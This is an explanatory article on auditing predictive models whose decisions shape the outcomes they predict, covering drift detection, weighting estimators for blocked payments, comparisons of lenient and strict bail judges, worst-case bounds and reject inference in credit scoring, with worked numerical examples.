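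Testing whether a model influences its own outcomes is difficult because most deployed models are deterministic, so people with the same features always get the same score. Suppose a lender's risk score is 10 points for each missed payment, and the default rate rises by 12 percentage points for each missed payment. The missed payments may account for the whole increase. Or they may account for only 2 percentage points, with each point of the score adding another percentage point because the lender charges more interest to people with higher scores. Both explanations fit the logs perfectly, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. If a new model gave only 5 points for each missed payment, the default rate would still rise by 12 percentage points per missed payment under the first explanation, but by only 7 under the second.

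Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that any of three conditions can resolve this ambiguity. One is randomness in the predictions, which gives people with the same features different scores. This randomness lets the auditor draw conclusions about any score that a person with given features had some chance of receiving. It may already be present, for example because a company adds noise to protect privacy. Lenders are unlikely to have such data, because regulation prevents them from setting interest rates at random.

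A deterministic score can also be enough if its formula is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. Let x be the number of missed payments, and suppose the score is 10x + 2x² while the direct effect of missed payments is linear. If the default rate is 7x + x² percent, the x² term must come from the score. Each point of the score therefore adds half a percentage point to the default rate, which leaves 2x as the direct effect. This calculation depends on the direct effect being linear, which the auditor cannot check using the same logs.

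The remaining condition is that predictions take only a few values, such as risk labels. A label changes abruptly at a cutoff while the features vary smoothly, as in the Wisconsin study. To apply the result to people far from the cutoff, the auditor must also assume that the label's effect does not depend on a person's features. The method based on a complex score needs the same assumption.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on American census data with simulated effects of known size. Under each condition, the second model predicted outcomes under a new model about as well as one trained on the new model's own data. When none of the conditions held, including the old predictions gave worse results than leaving them out. Errors also grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones, so the researchers recommend using the method for gradual updates. Their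 analysis assumes that a prediction about one person does not change anyone's features or other people's outcomes.

Perdomo and colleagues tried the method in Wisconsin too. Adding the warning system's scores and labels to a model of graduation raised its AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863. But the scores were deterministic within each year and varied between years only because the department retrained the system, so there may have been too little variation to reveal an effect.

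### Separating the model's influence from other drift

A model can also change which cases arrive, and an auditor may notice this as drift in a data stream. Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm when the data change, whatever the cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) presents CheckerBoard, a method for detecting drift caused by predictions.

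CheckerBoard temporarily replaces the model's predictions for some or all incoming cases. It divides the range of one feature into bands, assigns opposite predictions to neighbouring bands, and swaps them after a set number of cases. It then compares how common each kind of case is at the start and end of each period between swaps. If a kind of case becomes more common whenever it receives a particular prediction, the predictions are probably responsible, because an outside cause such as a recession would not follow the schedule of swaps.

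In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, CheckerBoard often detected the drift, but it worked poorly when outside shocks came more often than the swaps. It also worked less well once the deployed model had pushed the data to a stable state, since the data then stopped changing. On credit card data in which 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class, it failed at every drift strength tested. False alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs, even though the significance level was 1%, so an auditor should not rely on a single alarm.

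Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested two standard detectors. ADWIN, which monitors the data, detected drift caused by the deployed model more reliably than CheckerBoard did, but could not identify the cause. DDM, which monitors prediction errors, missed this drift in every test because feedback can make a model more accurate. An organisation that checks only for rising errors could therefore miss a self-fulfilling model. However, CheckerBoard requires organisations to misclassify some cases deliberately, and its developers have not yet tested it in live use.

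Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classifies drift by which part of the causal process changed, and finds that different origins produce different patterns in simulated data. These patterns could help an auditor decide what to test, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment, because higher interest rates may increase defaults in the same way whether a credit model or a central bank raised the rates.

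### When a test finds nothing

A null result may mean that the model has no influence, or that the test was too small to detect it. For an experiment that assigns yes/no predictions at random, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where a and b are the outcome rates under the two predictions. For rates of 12.0% and 10.5%, N is about 3,400. With that many cases, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about twice as many.

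| True outcome rates | Cases per group for a 50% chance of detection | Cases per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% and 10.5% | 900 | 1,800 |
| 12.0% and 10.5% | 3,400 | 7,000 |
| 11.25% and 10.5% | 13,200 | 27,000 |
| 10.8% and 10.5% | 81,000 | 166,000 |

Effects in real data can be even smaller. Gower-Winter and Krempl used data from a fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated placement as the prediction and clicks as the outcome. Placement had a statistically significant effect in the full menswear data. But clicks were rare and the effect was tiny, so tests on repeated samples of 10,000 detected it only 9% of the time, and tests on samples of 100,000 only 52%.

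An average effect can also be zero because a prediction helps some people and harms others. Testing subgroups may reveal this, but each subgroup has fewer cases.

Slow effects are easy to miss as well. In the earlier example of a default rate that climbs gradually from 10% to 20%, the rate has risen only 2 percentage points after one month. Detecting that rise takes almost 20 times as many cases as detecting the full 10-point rise. In Wisconsin, researchers had to wait more than four years after an eighth-grade prediction to learn whether the student graduated on time. Testing only early outcomes is quicker, but borrowers who default in the first month may differ from those who default in the third year.

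Finally, staff may not have used the predictions. If they read only a third of the scores, the average effect will be about a third as large, and the auditor will need nine times as many cases to detect it. Perdomo and colleagues checked login records and found that about two-thirds of Wisconsin's districts viewed the warning system's results each year. They limited their cutoff analysis to districts that logged in regularly. But students who graduated on time by 2021 had started high school by 2017, and the records began in 2018, so they cannot show whether schools looked at the scores when those students arrived.

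Logins also don't show what schools did next. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on the help students received. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) paused the system that October to explore tools that would better meet schools' needs. Without records of that help, an auditor cannot tell whether schools ignored the scores or tried to help and failed. If schools ignored the scores, a null result would be weak evidence of what would happen if they acted on them.

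## Estimating outcomes that the decisions left unobserved

A payment company that blocks a payment never learns whether the cardholder would have disputed it. How well an auditor can estimate such missing outcomes depends mainly on whether the organisation is willing to make random exceptions to its rule. If it lets through a few randomly chosen cases that the rule would normally stop, the auditor can estimate the missing outcomes with a known margin of error. Otherwise the auditor has to rely on records of why past decisions were made, on differences between decision-makers, or on a range wide enough to cover whatever the missing outcomes might have been.

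### Letting a few blocked payments through

Suppose a fraud model flags 10,000 payments in a month. The company lets a random 5% through and blocks the rest, and 150 of the 500 payments let through turn out to be fraudulent. Each flagged payment had a 1 in 20 chance of going through, so each one that did represents 20 flagged payments. The auditor therefore estimates 20 × 150 = 3,000 frauds among the 10,000, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 30%. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/500), or about 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 26% to 34%.

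Sensitivity also depends on the frauds that the model missed. The company can count these because it lets all unflagged payments through. If there were 1,980, the estimated total is 4,980 and the sensitivity is 3,000/4,980, or 60%. (Engineers usually call PPV "precision" and sensitivity "recall".)

| Basis for the flagged payments | Frauds among 10,000 flagged | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
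| Assume no block was correct | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Estimate from random exceptions | 3,000 | 30% (26–34%) | 60% (57–63%) |
| Assume every block was correct | 10,000 | 100% | 83% |

Without the exceptions, the company's records would be consistent with every row of the table. A fraud team that counted every blocked payment as a success would report the bottom row and overlook the roughly 7,000 that were legitimate.

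Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, describes how the payment company Stripe came to use this method. A year after building its first fraud model, the company trained a new one in the same way, and it performed much worse. The main cause was that the first model had blocked much of the fraud, so the second had little of it to learn from. Fraudsters had also changed their behaviour, but not enough to explain the drop. In the abstract of an earlier talk, Manapat adds that a model trained on the fraud that remains will be biased towards the kinds that the old model missed. Stripe solved this by giving each exception the same weight in training as in evaluation, which is 20 if the company lets through 5%.

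The exceptions also let the auditor test other rules. To estimate what would happen if the company blocked payments with a score above 62 instead of above 50, the auditor applies the new cutoff to the payments that went through and adds up their weights. The same log can be used to test any number of candidate models, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions the company runs.

### Why the weights work and when they become unstable

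For each flagged payment i, let Yᵢ be 1 if the payment would prove fraudulent when allowed, and 0 otherwise. Let Dᵢ be 1 if the company allows it, and let pᵢ be its propensity, here the probability that the company allows it. Inverse probability weighting estimates the number of frauds as

T = Σ DᵢYᵢ/pᵢ.

A payment contributes Yᵢ/pᵢ with probability pᵢ and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is pᵢ × Yᵢ/pᵢ = Yᵢ, so over many repetitions T averages to the true number of frauds. This holds even if the propensities differ between payments, provided the auditor knows them and none is zero.

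Small propensities make any single estimate unreliable, however. If the company draws each exception independently, the variance of T is

Σ Yᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ.

With a propensity of 5%, each fraud adds 19 to the variance, and the standard error of the total is √(3,000 × 19), or about 240 frauds. With a propensity of 0.1%, each fraud adds 999.

Companies have good reason to choose small propensities because every fraud they let through costs money. Manapat recommends allowing more payments near the cutoff, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Suppose 2,000 of the flagged payments have very high scores and 1,800 of these are fraudulent, while the other 8,000 include 1,200 frauds. Cutting the propensity of the high-scoring payments from 5% to 0.1% would reduce the expected number of frauds let through from 150 to about 62. But only about two high-scoring payments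 would go through each month, and each would count 1,000 times in the estimate, so the standard error would rise from 240 to about 1,350. In roughly one month in seven, no high-scoring payment would go through, and the estimate would be near 1,200 frauds instead of 3,000.

Stripe had this problem when it tracked accuracy over a rolling 90-day window. The figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left. An auditor can ask for a minimum propensity, or cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. Dividing the weighted number of frauds by the weighted number of payments, instead of the actual number of payments, also helps. With 5% exceptions, this reduces the standard error from 240 to about 200, because it corrects for months in which the company happens to let through more or fewer payments than expected.

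These calculations also require the cases to be independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, and blocking one attempt may prompt the next. Manapat handles this by making the exception for the whole checkout session, so that the company either allows every attempt or blocks them all.

Exceptions cost money, so an organisation has to decide how long to continue them. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studies a simplified lender that cannot tell applicants apart and learns their repayment rate only by lending. If the lender values future profits less than present ones, its best policy is to stop lending for good once the estimated repayment rate falls below a threshold. It then gets no more data, so it cannot find out whether the early borrowers were unusually bad. If the lender weights all future periods equally, its best policy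 always keeps some chance of accepting an applicant. An organisation may therefore have a sound commercial reason to end exceptions while an auditor still needs the data from them.

### Adding a model of the outcome

An auditor can often get a steadier estimate by also fitting a model that predicts the outcome from the features x of each case. Let m(x) be its prediction. The doubly robust estimate adds up the predictions for all flagged payments, then uses the exceptions to correct them:

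T = Σ [m(xᵢ) + Dᵢ(Yᵢ − m(xᵢ))/pᵢ].

Suppose the outcome model gives every flagged payment a 40% chance of being fraudulent. It predicts 4,000 frauds in total, including 200 among the 500 exceptions. Only 150 of the exceptions were fraudulent, so the model predicted 50 too many there, which scales to 20 × 50 = 1,000 too many overall. The corrected estimate is 3,000 frauds.

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the propensities or the outcome model is right. Here the propensities were right, so the correction removed the outcome model's error. If the outcome model had been right, it would have predicted 150 frauds among the exceptions, and the correction would have been zero regardless of the weights.

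If both the outcome model and the weights are wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be badly off. Suppose the company let through 5% of flagged payments, but the auditor believes it let through 4% and so uses a weight of 25. Weighting alone would give 3,750 frauds. The doubly robust estimate would be 4,000 − 25 × 50 = 2,750, which is closer to the truth. But if the outcome model predicted fraud for every flagged payment, the doubly robust estimate would be 10,000 − 25 × 350 = 1,250, which is much worse than weighting alone.

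When the company sets and logs the propensities itself, the auditor needs the outcome model only to reduce variance. In the example with 0.1% exceptions, a model that predicted a 90% risk for the high-scoring payments and 15% for the rest would cut the standard error from 1,350 to about 450.

### Working from past decisions without an experiment

If nobody made random exceptions, the auditor can estimate propensities from past decisions. For example, if loan officers approved half of the applicants with a certain income and credit history, each approved applicant of that kind counts twice. This works under two conditions. The first is overlap, which here means that every relevant kind of case had some chance of having its outcome observed. The second is no hidden confounding, which means that among cases with the same recorded features, whether anyone observed the outcome is unrelated to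 what the outcome would be. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that under the second condition, selective labels are what statisticians call data missing at random.

An auditor can at least partly check overlap by counting how many cases of each kind have a recorded outcome. Overlap fails under a strict cutoff, because no outcomes are recorded for cases above it. It can also fail when people make the decisions. Staff at a child-protection hotline, for instance, learn what a home visit would find only if they send an investigator. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that if staff always dismiss a certain kind of call, no weighting can recover the missing outcomes.

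De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' decisions as a substitute for the missing outcomes. Their method predicts what staff would decide about each child-welfare call and checks whether the prediction depends on the past decisions of many workers or only a few. If many workers appear to agree, the method treats their decision as the correct answer. Existing models predicted whether a child would be removed from home, and the method improved precision for calls that staff considered high-risk but that did not lead to removal. But it assumes that experts who agree are right. The researchers acknowledge that experts may share a bias, which the recorded data alone cannot reveal. In an audit of a payment-fraud system, the same assumption comes close to counting every blocked payment as fraud.

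Expert opinion may sometimes be the only evidence of an unobserved outcome. Once doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements of what would have happened to such patients. An auditor who compares a model with these judgements should report the result as agreement with experts.

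Hidden confounding is harder to deal with because the auditor cannot test for it from the logs. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 50 of them, and five fail to appear in court. Inverse probability weighting gives an estimate of ten failures if the judge had released all 100. This is right if the judge's choice had nothing to do with risk. But the judge may have detained the 50 who seemed evasive at the hearing, 20 of whom would have failed to appear. The true number would then be 25, and the court's records would look the same. A doubly robust estimate would also be ten, because an outcome model trained on the released defendants would make the same mistake.

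Medical testing can create the same problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines models that use electrocardiograms to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Whether a patient gets the test that would settle the diagnosis depends partly on clinical information that the model does not receive. The auditor can still use that information to estimate the propensities if the hospital recorded it. Otherwise, the auditor needs other evidence or a stronger assumption.

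Economists have long handled such cases by modelling the decision and the outcome together. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (Khan, Tamer and Yao, 2025) uses one equation for whether a judge releases a defendant and another for whether the defendant returns to court. Each equation has a term for unrecorded influences, and the two terms may be related, for example if evasive defendants are more likely both to be detained and to miss court. The method requires these terms to be independent of the recorded features, but they need not follow a particular distribution. They would not be independent if, for example, judges' impressions varied more for young defendants than for older ones.

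### Comparing lenient and strict judges

A court is unlikely to agree to release defendants at random after a judge has decided to detain them. But many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others, so a defendant one judge detained might have been released by another. Suppose three judges handle similar groups of defendants, with caseloads large enough that chance differences do not matter.

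| Judge | Released per 1,000 | Released and failed to appear | Failures if all 1,000 were released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 60 | 60 to 460 |
| B | 800 | 160 | 160 to 360 |
| C | 900 | 150 | 150 to 250 |

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction for comparing a model with human judges. To compare a model with judge A, the auditor starts with the 900 people whom judge C released. The model ranks them by risk, and the auditor treats the 300 riskiest as detained. This leaves 600 people, the same number that A released, and the court knows whether each of them appeared. If 45 of them failed to appear, the model's choices led to fewer failures than A's 60 at the same release rate.

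Contraction avoids guessing missing outcomes, but it cannot evaluate a rule that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. It also leaves judge C's 100 detained defendants in detention, even if the model would have released some of them. The 45 failures therefore reflect both the model's ranking and whatever C noticed in court.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences between judges to study bail decisions in New York City. In its simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. A common objection is that judges see things the data lack, such as a defendant's manner or whether relatives came to court. This information could make judges better than the simulations suggest, but it could also mislead them.

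One way to find out whether private information improves judges' decisions is to look at cases in which they overrule an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) did this for bail decisions and found that 90% of judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Private information did not make most judges' overrides better in that setting, but the remaining 10% are a reason not to assume that it never helps.

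*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which the judge saw a recommendation from a pretrial risk assessment in some cases but not in others. Random assignment lets researchers measure a change in accuracy without knowing every outcome. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, whom the judge either releases or detains. Without advice, the judge releases 140 people who reoffend and 560 who do not. With advice, the judge releases 120 who reoffend and 590 who do not.

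Nobody knows how many of the detained people would have reoffended, but apart from chance, the two groups contain the same number of potential reoffenders. If 20 fewer of them are free in the group with advice, 20 more must be in detention. Similarly, if 30 more harmless people are free in that group, 30 fewer must be in detention. The advice has therefore prevented 50 errors, even though the total number of errors remains unknown.

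In the trial, the advice did not improve the accuracy of judges' decisions about cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate. These findings do not directly contradict the New York result, which came from a different algorithm and court, but they do mean that the gains in New York are not good evidence for a risk score used elsewhere.

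### Using the choice of judge as an instrument

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, compare judges more formally by treating the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. This approach has three conditions: judges must differ in how they decide, their assignment must be unrelated to defendants' unrecorded characteristics after controlling for recorded ones, and the judge must affect the recorded outcome only through the release decision. Random assignment guarantees only the second of these conditions.

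Even when all these conditions hold, they do not determine how many defendants would fail to appear if the court released everyone. With two judges, the instrumental-variable estimate of that rate is

(difference in failures per 1,000)/(difference in releases per 1,000).

For judges A and C, this is (150 − 60)/(900 − 600) = 30%. That estimate is impossible, because at most 250 of C's 1,000 defendants (25%) could have failed to appear, counting the 150 who did and all 100 whom C detained. The formula treats the additional people whom a lenient judge releases as typical of all defendants, but they are usually riskier than average.

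Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct only if the judge's effect on a defendant's chance of release is unrelated to the defendant's hidden risk. This would be true if the records contained everything needed to predict the outcome, or if unrecorded facts changed the chance of release by the same amount under every judge. They consider the condition too strong for many real applications.

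Some researchers instead plot each judge's failure rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, and extend the line to a release rate of 100%. This avoids assuming that the additional defendants would fail at the same rate as those already released, but the result depends on the shape assumed for the line beyond the most lenient judge.

Judges may also differ in ways that a single leniency score cannot capture. If C released everyone whom B would release, plus 100 others, C could not have fewer failures than B. The table shows 150 failures for C and 160 for B, so B must release some people whom C would not. Sithole's *Multi Margin Selection in Leniency Designs* found that, in felony bail data, a single leniency score failed a statistical test for Black defendants but not for others.

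### Reporting a range

If none of these assumptions is credible, the auditor can calculate worst-case bounds. The number of failures is lowest if every detained person would have appeared in court, and highest if none would have. The last column of the table shows the resulting range for each judge. Because the judges received comparable defendants, the true rate must lie within all three ranges. It is therefore at least 16%, the bottom of B's range, and at most 25%, the top of C's. Chen and colleagues show that this is the narrowest range the data allow without further assumptions.

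Further assumptions can narrow the range. If the auditor could justify assuming that no defendant has more than a 50% chance of failing to appear, even given everything the judge may have known, then at most 50 of C's 100 detained defendants would be expected to fail to appear. The upper bound would fall from 25% to 20%. The auditor should report both ranges so readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the assumption.

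The same approach works for a model's accuracy. Suppose a model flags 150 of judge C's defendants. C released 90 of them, of whom 36 failed to appear, and detained the other 60. Among those released, the PPV is 40%. Among all 150, it could be anywhere from 24% (36/150) to 64% (96/150). This range shows that the model meets a required PPV of 20%, but not whether it meets one of 50%.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) takes a similar approach to the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It derives ranges when judges use unrecorded information, and exact values only under overlap and the assumption that outcomes are missing at random.

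Bounds on the average loss can be narrow even when bounds on the worst losses are wide. Suppose a lender does not know the outcomes of 50 out of 1,000 applicants, and each loan could lose up to $10,000. Among the other 950, the 50 largest losses are $4,000 each. The missing outcomes can change the average loss by at most $500 per applicant, but the average of the worst 5% of losses could be anywhere from $4,000 to $10,000. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives bounds for averages of the worst losses and a way to rank groups of cases by how much uncertainty observing their outcomes would remove per unit of cost. An organisation that can make only a few random exceptions could use this ranking to decide where to make them.

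Training with bounds does not always reduce accuracy. In a simulation with loan data, Chen and colleagues' bounds-based method outperformed the exact formula even when the formula's assumption held, perhaps because the ratio in the formula is hard to estimate.

### A new rule in an old population

All these methods estimate how a new rule would have performed on the cases that arrived under the old one. In the notation of performative prediction, they score the new model θ on data from D(φ), where φ is the old model, but once deployed, θ will receive data from D(θ). In the framework of Valdrighi and colleagues, a deployed model first changes the population and then determines whose outcomes are observed. Weighting can correct for the missing outcomes, but not for the change in the population.

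Decision-makers may also change their behavior when an algorithm advises them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations protected judges from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime. Records from before the recommendations would not have shown this effect. But in *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) finds that, across the wider research on pretrial and sentencing decisions, such tools have had modest effects at most, so an auditor should not assume that judges will follow a new rule as fully as they do in a simulation.

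In the payment example, the current model misses 1,980 of an estimated 4,980 frauds. Suppose an auditor calculates from the logs that a new model would stop 4,000 of them and miss 980. After the company deploys it, the fraudsters behind 1,000 of those 4,000 payments give up, and those behind another 1,000 switch to a kind of payment that the model allows. The new model then stops 2,000 frauds and misses 1,980, as many as the old model missed. Its sensitivity is 50%, not the 80% the auditor calculated. The auditor could use random exceptions under the new model to measure its accuracy on the payments that now arrive, but only once it is in use.

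## Credit scoring: measuring risk among rejected applicants

A scorecard is a model that estimates a loan applicant's chance of default from facts such as income, existing debts and past repayments. The lender approves applicants whose estimated risk is below a cutoff and rejects the rest. It later learns which approved applicants repaid, and uses their records to judge the scorecard and build the next one. Lenders call a loan "bad" if it ends in default or long arrears. Reject inference is their term for any method that uses rejected applicants' data, usually by estimating how they would have repaid.

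If a lender follows its scorecard strictly and keeps every feature the scorecard used, an auditor can reproduce each decision and so knows why some applicants have no outcomes. The auditor still has to extrapolate from safer applicants, because no outcomes exist above the risk cutoff.

When staff override a scorecard for reasons the lender does not record, an auditor may be unable to correct for the difference between accepted and rejected applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who reject applicants with a County Court Judgment, a court order to pay a debt, even when the scorecard would approve them. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same score and 100 of them have such a judgment. Of those 100, 40 would default, compared with 90 of the other 900. Staff approve all 900 but only 20 of the 100, and eight of the 20 default. If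 the lender recorded the judgments, the auditor can count each of the 20 five times, because staff approved one in five, and estimate the correct total of 90 + 40 = 130 defaults. If it did not, the auditor sees 98 defaults among 920 apparently identical borrowers and estimates 107 for all 1,000 applicants.

Applicants whose outcomes are missing are not always riskier. *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) notes that some approved applicants never take the loan, perhaps because they found a better offer. Staff may also approve a low-scoring applicant who shows proof of being able to repay.

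### What each method assumes

The simplest approach is to ignore the rejects and assume the pattern among approved applicants continues beyond the cutoff. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that this can work for logistic regression, the standard scorecard formula. If approval decisions depended only on recorded features and the formula has the right form, a logistic regression fitted to approved applicants approaches the correct model as the data grow, but a decision tree may not.

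Some lenders instead treat all rejects as defaulters, which assumes that every rejection was correct. In parceling, a less extreme method, the analyst groups applicants into bands by score and assumes that rejects in each band would have defaulted more often than approved applicants by a chosen factor. Ehrhardt and colleagues describe a factor of 1.15 as common in-house practice. With that factor, if 20% of approved applicants in a band defaulted, the analyst would assume that 23% of its rejects would have done so. The factor represents the analyst's belief about how much staff knew, and the data cannot confirm it.

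Reweighting gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble rejected ones. Like the inverse probability weighting described earlier, it requires overlap and no hidden confounding.

Heckman-type models are designed for decisions that depended on unrecorded information. They model approval and default together, like the two-equation method for bail decisions described earlier, but the usual versions also assume that the unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, these models beat the researchers' own method only when staff overrode more than 20% of the scorecard's decisions, and they predicted very poorly when the scorecard alone decided.

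Self-learning uses the scorecard's own predictions in place of missing outcomes. As *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains, the analyst trains a model on approved applicants, uses it to label selected rejects good or bad, adds them to the training data and retrains. The method assumes that the model's confident predictions are right, even for people unlike those in its training data. An early mistake can therefore carry into later rounds of training.

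Labeling rejects with predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no outcomes does not avoid the problem. Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that refitting a logistic regression once on these labels gives exactly the original model, so the rejects add no information about repayment.

A check on past rejections can be circular in the same way. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of lending to small Malaysian businesses, applied a scorecard built on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated 256 of them high-risk, which the researchers took as a sign that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But none of the 264 had a repayment outcome, so the result shows only that the scorecard's ratings mostly matched the earlier decisions.

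Another approach relies on a "shadow variable", a feature that predicts default but did not influence approval once the other features and the outcome are taken into account. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined an earlier study he had co-authored, which used months at the current address as the shadow variable. The data came from a German bank that approved 4,000 of 9,780 applications and recorded 169 defaults. Months at the address had little influence on approval but also barely predicted default, so the data could not show how selective the bank had been. The estimated factor by which being a good risk multiplied an applicant's odds of approval had a 95% range of 1.6 to about 630,000.

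Bücker found no usable shadow variable among the bank's other features, nor in 1.8 million applications to the American company Lending Club in 2014. He proves that this is expected when a lender approves people using the best available scorecard for predicting default. Any feature that improves that scorecard's predictions is already part of it, and so influences approval. The exception is a feature whose relationship to default the scorecard cannot represent, such as a U-shaped relationship in a linear scorecard.

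### A test on randomly approved loans

Kozodoi and colleagues checked methods developed on a lender's ordinary records against loans it had approved without scoring the applicants, evidence that most studies of reject inference lack. The lender, Monedo, made small consumer loans in Spain. The data covered 2013 to 2019 and included 2,409 features per application. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was in arrears for at least three consecutive months.

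| Group | Applications | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after scoring | 39,579 | 39% |
| Rejected after scoring | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Approved at random | 1,967 | 66% |

The researchers trained scorecards with different methods and measured their AUC on the randomly approved loans. They also calculated the bad rate a lender would get by approving only the safest applicants, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

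| Training method | AUC | Bad rate among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejects | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Treat all rejects as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Heckman-type, two-step | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Standard self-learning | 0.806 | 23.9% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning, leaves out the rejects least like approved applicants, because their outcomes are hardest to predict, and those most like approved applicants, because they add little new information. A simple model labels some of the remaining rejects, and a more powerful one then learns from the enlarged data. In simulations, labeling only about 3% to 9% of rejects worked best. Labeling more made the training data more representative but added too many wrong labels.

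The other methods gained little or nothing over ignoring rejects, and treating all rejects as bad made results much worse. Ehrhardt and colleagues also found that no method was consistently best when they tested methods on three loan portfolios from the French lender Crédit Agricole, where only 2% to 6% of loans were bad. They had no randomly approved loans, so they hid the outcomes of some approved applicants and treated them as rejects. They advise lenders to use only data on approved loans, unless they have good information about the rejects or about how staff made decisions.

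Researchers disagree about whether reject inference helps. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some attribute any benefit to chance, while others expect moderate improvements. Newer methods try to limit extrapolation. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) uses outlier detection to choose which rejects to label. A later abstract on the same method, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, reports a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and a measure designed for reject inference. Without repayment outcomes for rejects, an auditor cannot tell which side of that trade-off is better for the whole applicant pool.

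### Estimating a scorecard's accuracy

Kozodoi and colleagues found a larger benefit from changing how the lender evaluates a scorecard. They used several methods to estimate each scorecard's AUC without the randomly approved loans, then compared the estimates with the AUC on those loans. The root mean square error was 0.123 when they ignored rejects, 0.128 when they reweighted approved applicants, and 0.011 with their Bayesian evaluation. An error of 0.123 could make a scorecard with an AUC of 0.80 appear to have one of about 0.68 or 0.92.

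Bayesian evaluation works as follows:

1. Combine approved applicants, whose outcomes are known, with rejected applicants from the same period, in the proportions in which the lender approves and rejects people.
2. Give each reject a prior, meaning an assumed probability of default. This can be the score the lender used when it made the decision, or a new score from a past scorecard.
3. Draw a random outcome for each reject. Someone with a prior of 70% becomes bad in 70% of draws.
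4. Calculate the AUC, or any other measure, on the combined group.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new draws and keep a running average. Stop when another draw barely changes it, or after a set number of rounds.

However, repeated draws do not add evidence about the rejects, and the estimate depends on the priors. Suppose a scorecard gives half of the rejects a 50% risk of default and the other half a 90% risk, but 70% of each half would default. The scores then do not help predict which rejects would default, so their AUC in this group is 0.50. If the auditor also uses these scores as the priors, the randomly drawn outcomes will tend to follow the scorecard's ranking, and the estimated AUC among rejects will be 0.74.

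In simulations, Bayesian evaluation remained more accurate than ignoring rejects even when Kozodoi and colleagues added a lot of error to the priors. It became less accurate when decisions depended on a hidden feature, but was still more accurate than the alternatives. The Monedo result is strong evidence that the method worked for that lender, but another lender's old scores may be worse. An auditor should repeat the calculation with different priors and check the result against random approvals, if any exist.

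Better evaluation raised profit more than better training did because it helped the lender decide how many applicants to approve. Kozodoi and colleagues estimated profits for an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, using American figures for small loans. A repaid loan earns about $65, and a default costs about $155 if the lender loses half of what the borrower owes, so the lender breaks even when 29.5% of borrowers default.

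If the lender approves more people and expects 25% of the additional borrowers to default, it expects to earn $10 on each additional loan. If 45% default instead, it will lose $34 on each. Better training has a smaller effect because it only improves the ranking of applicants. Bias-aware self-learning lowered the bad rate by 1.35 percentage points compared with reweighting, which is worth $2.97 per loan.

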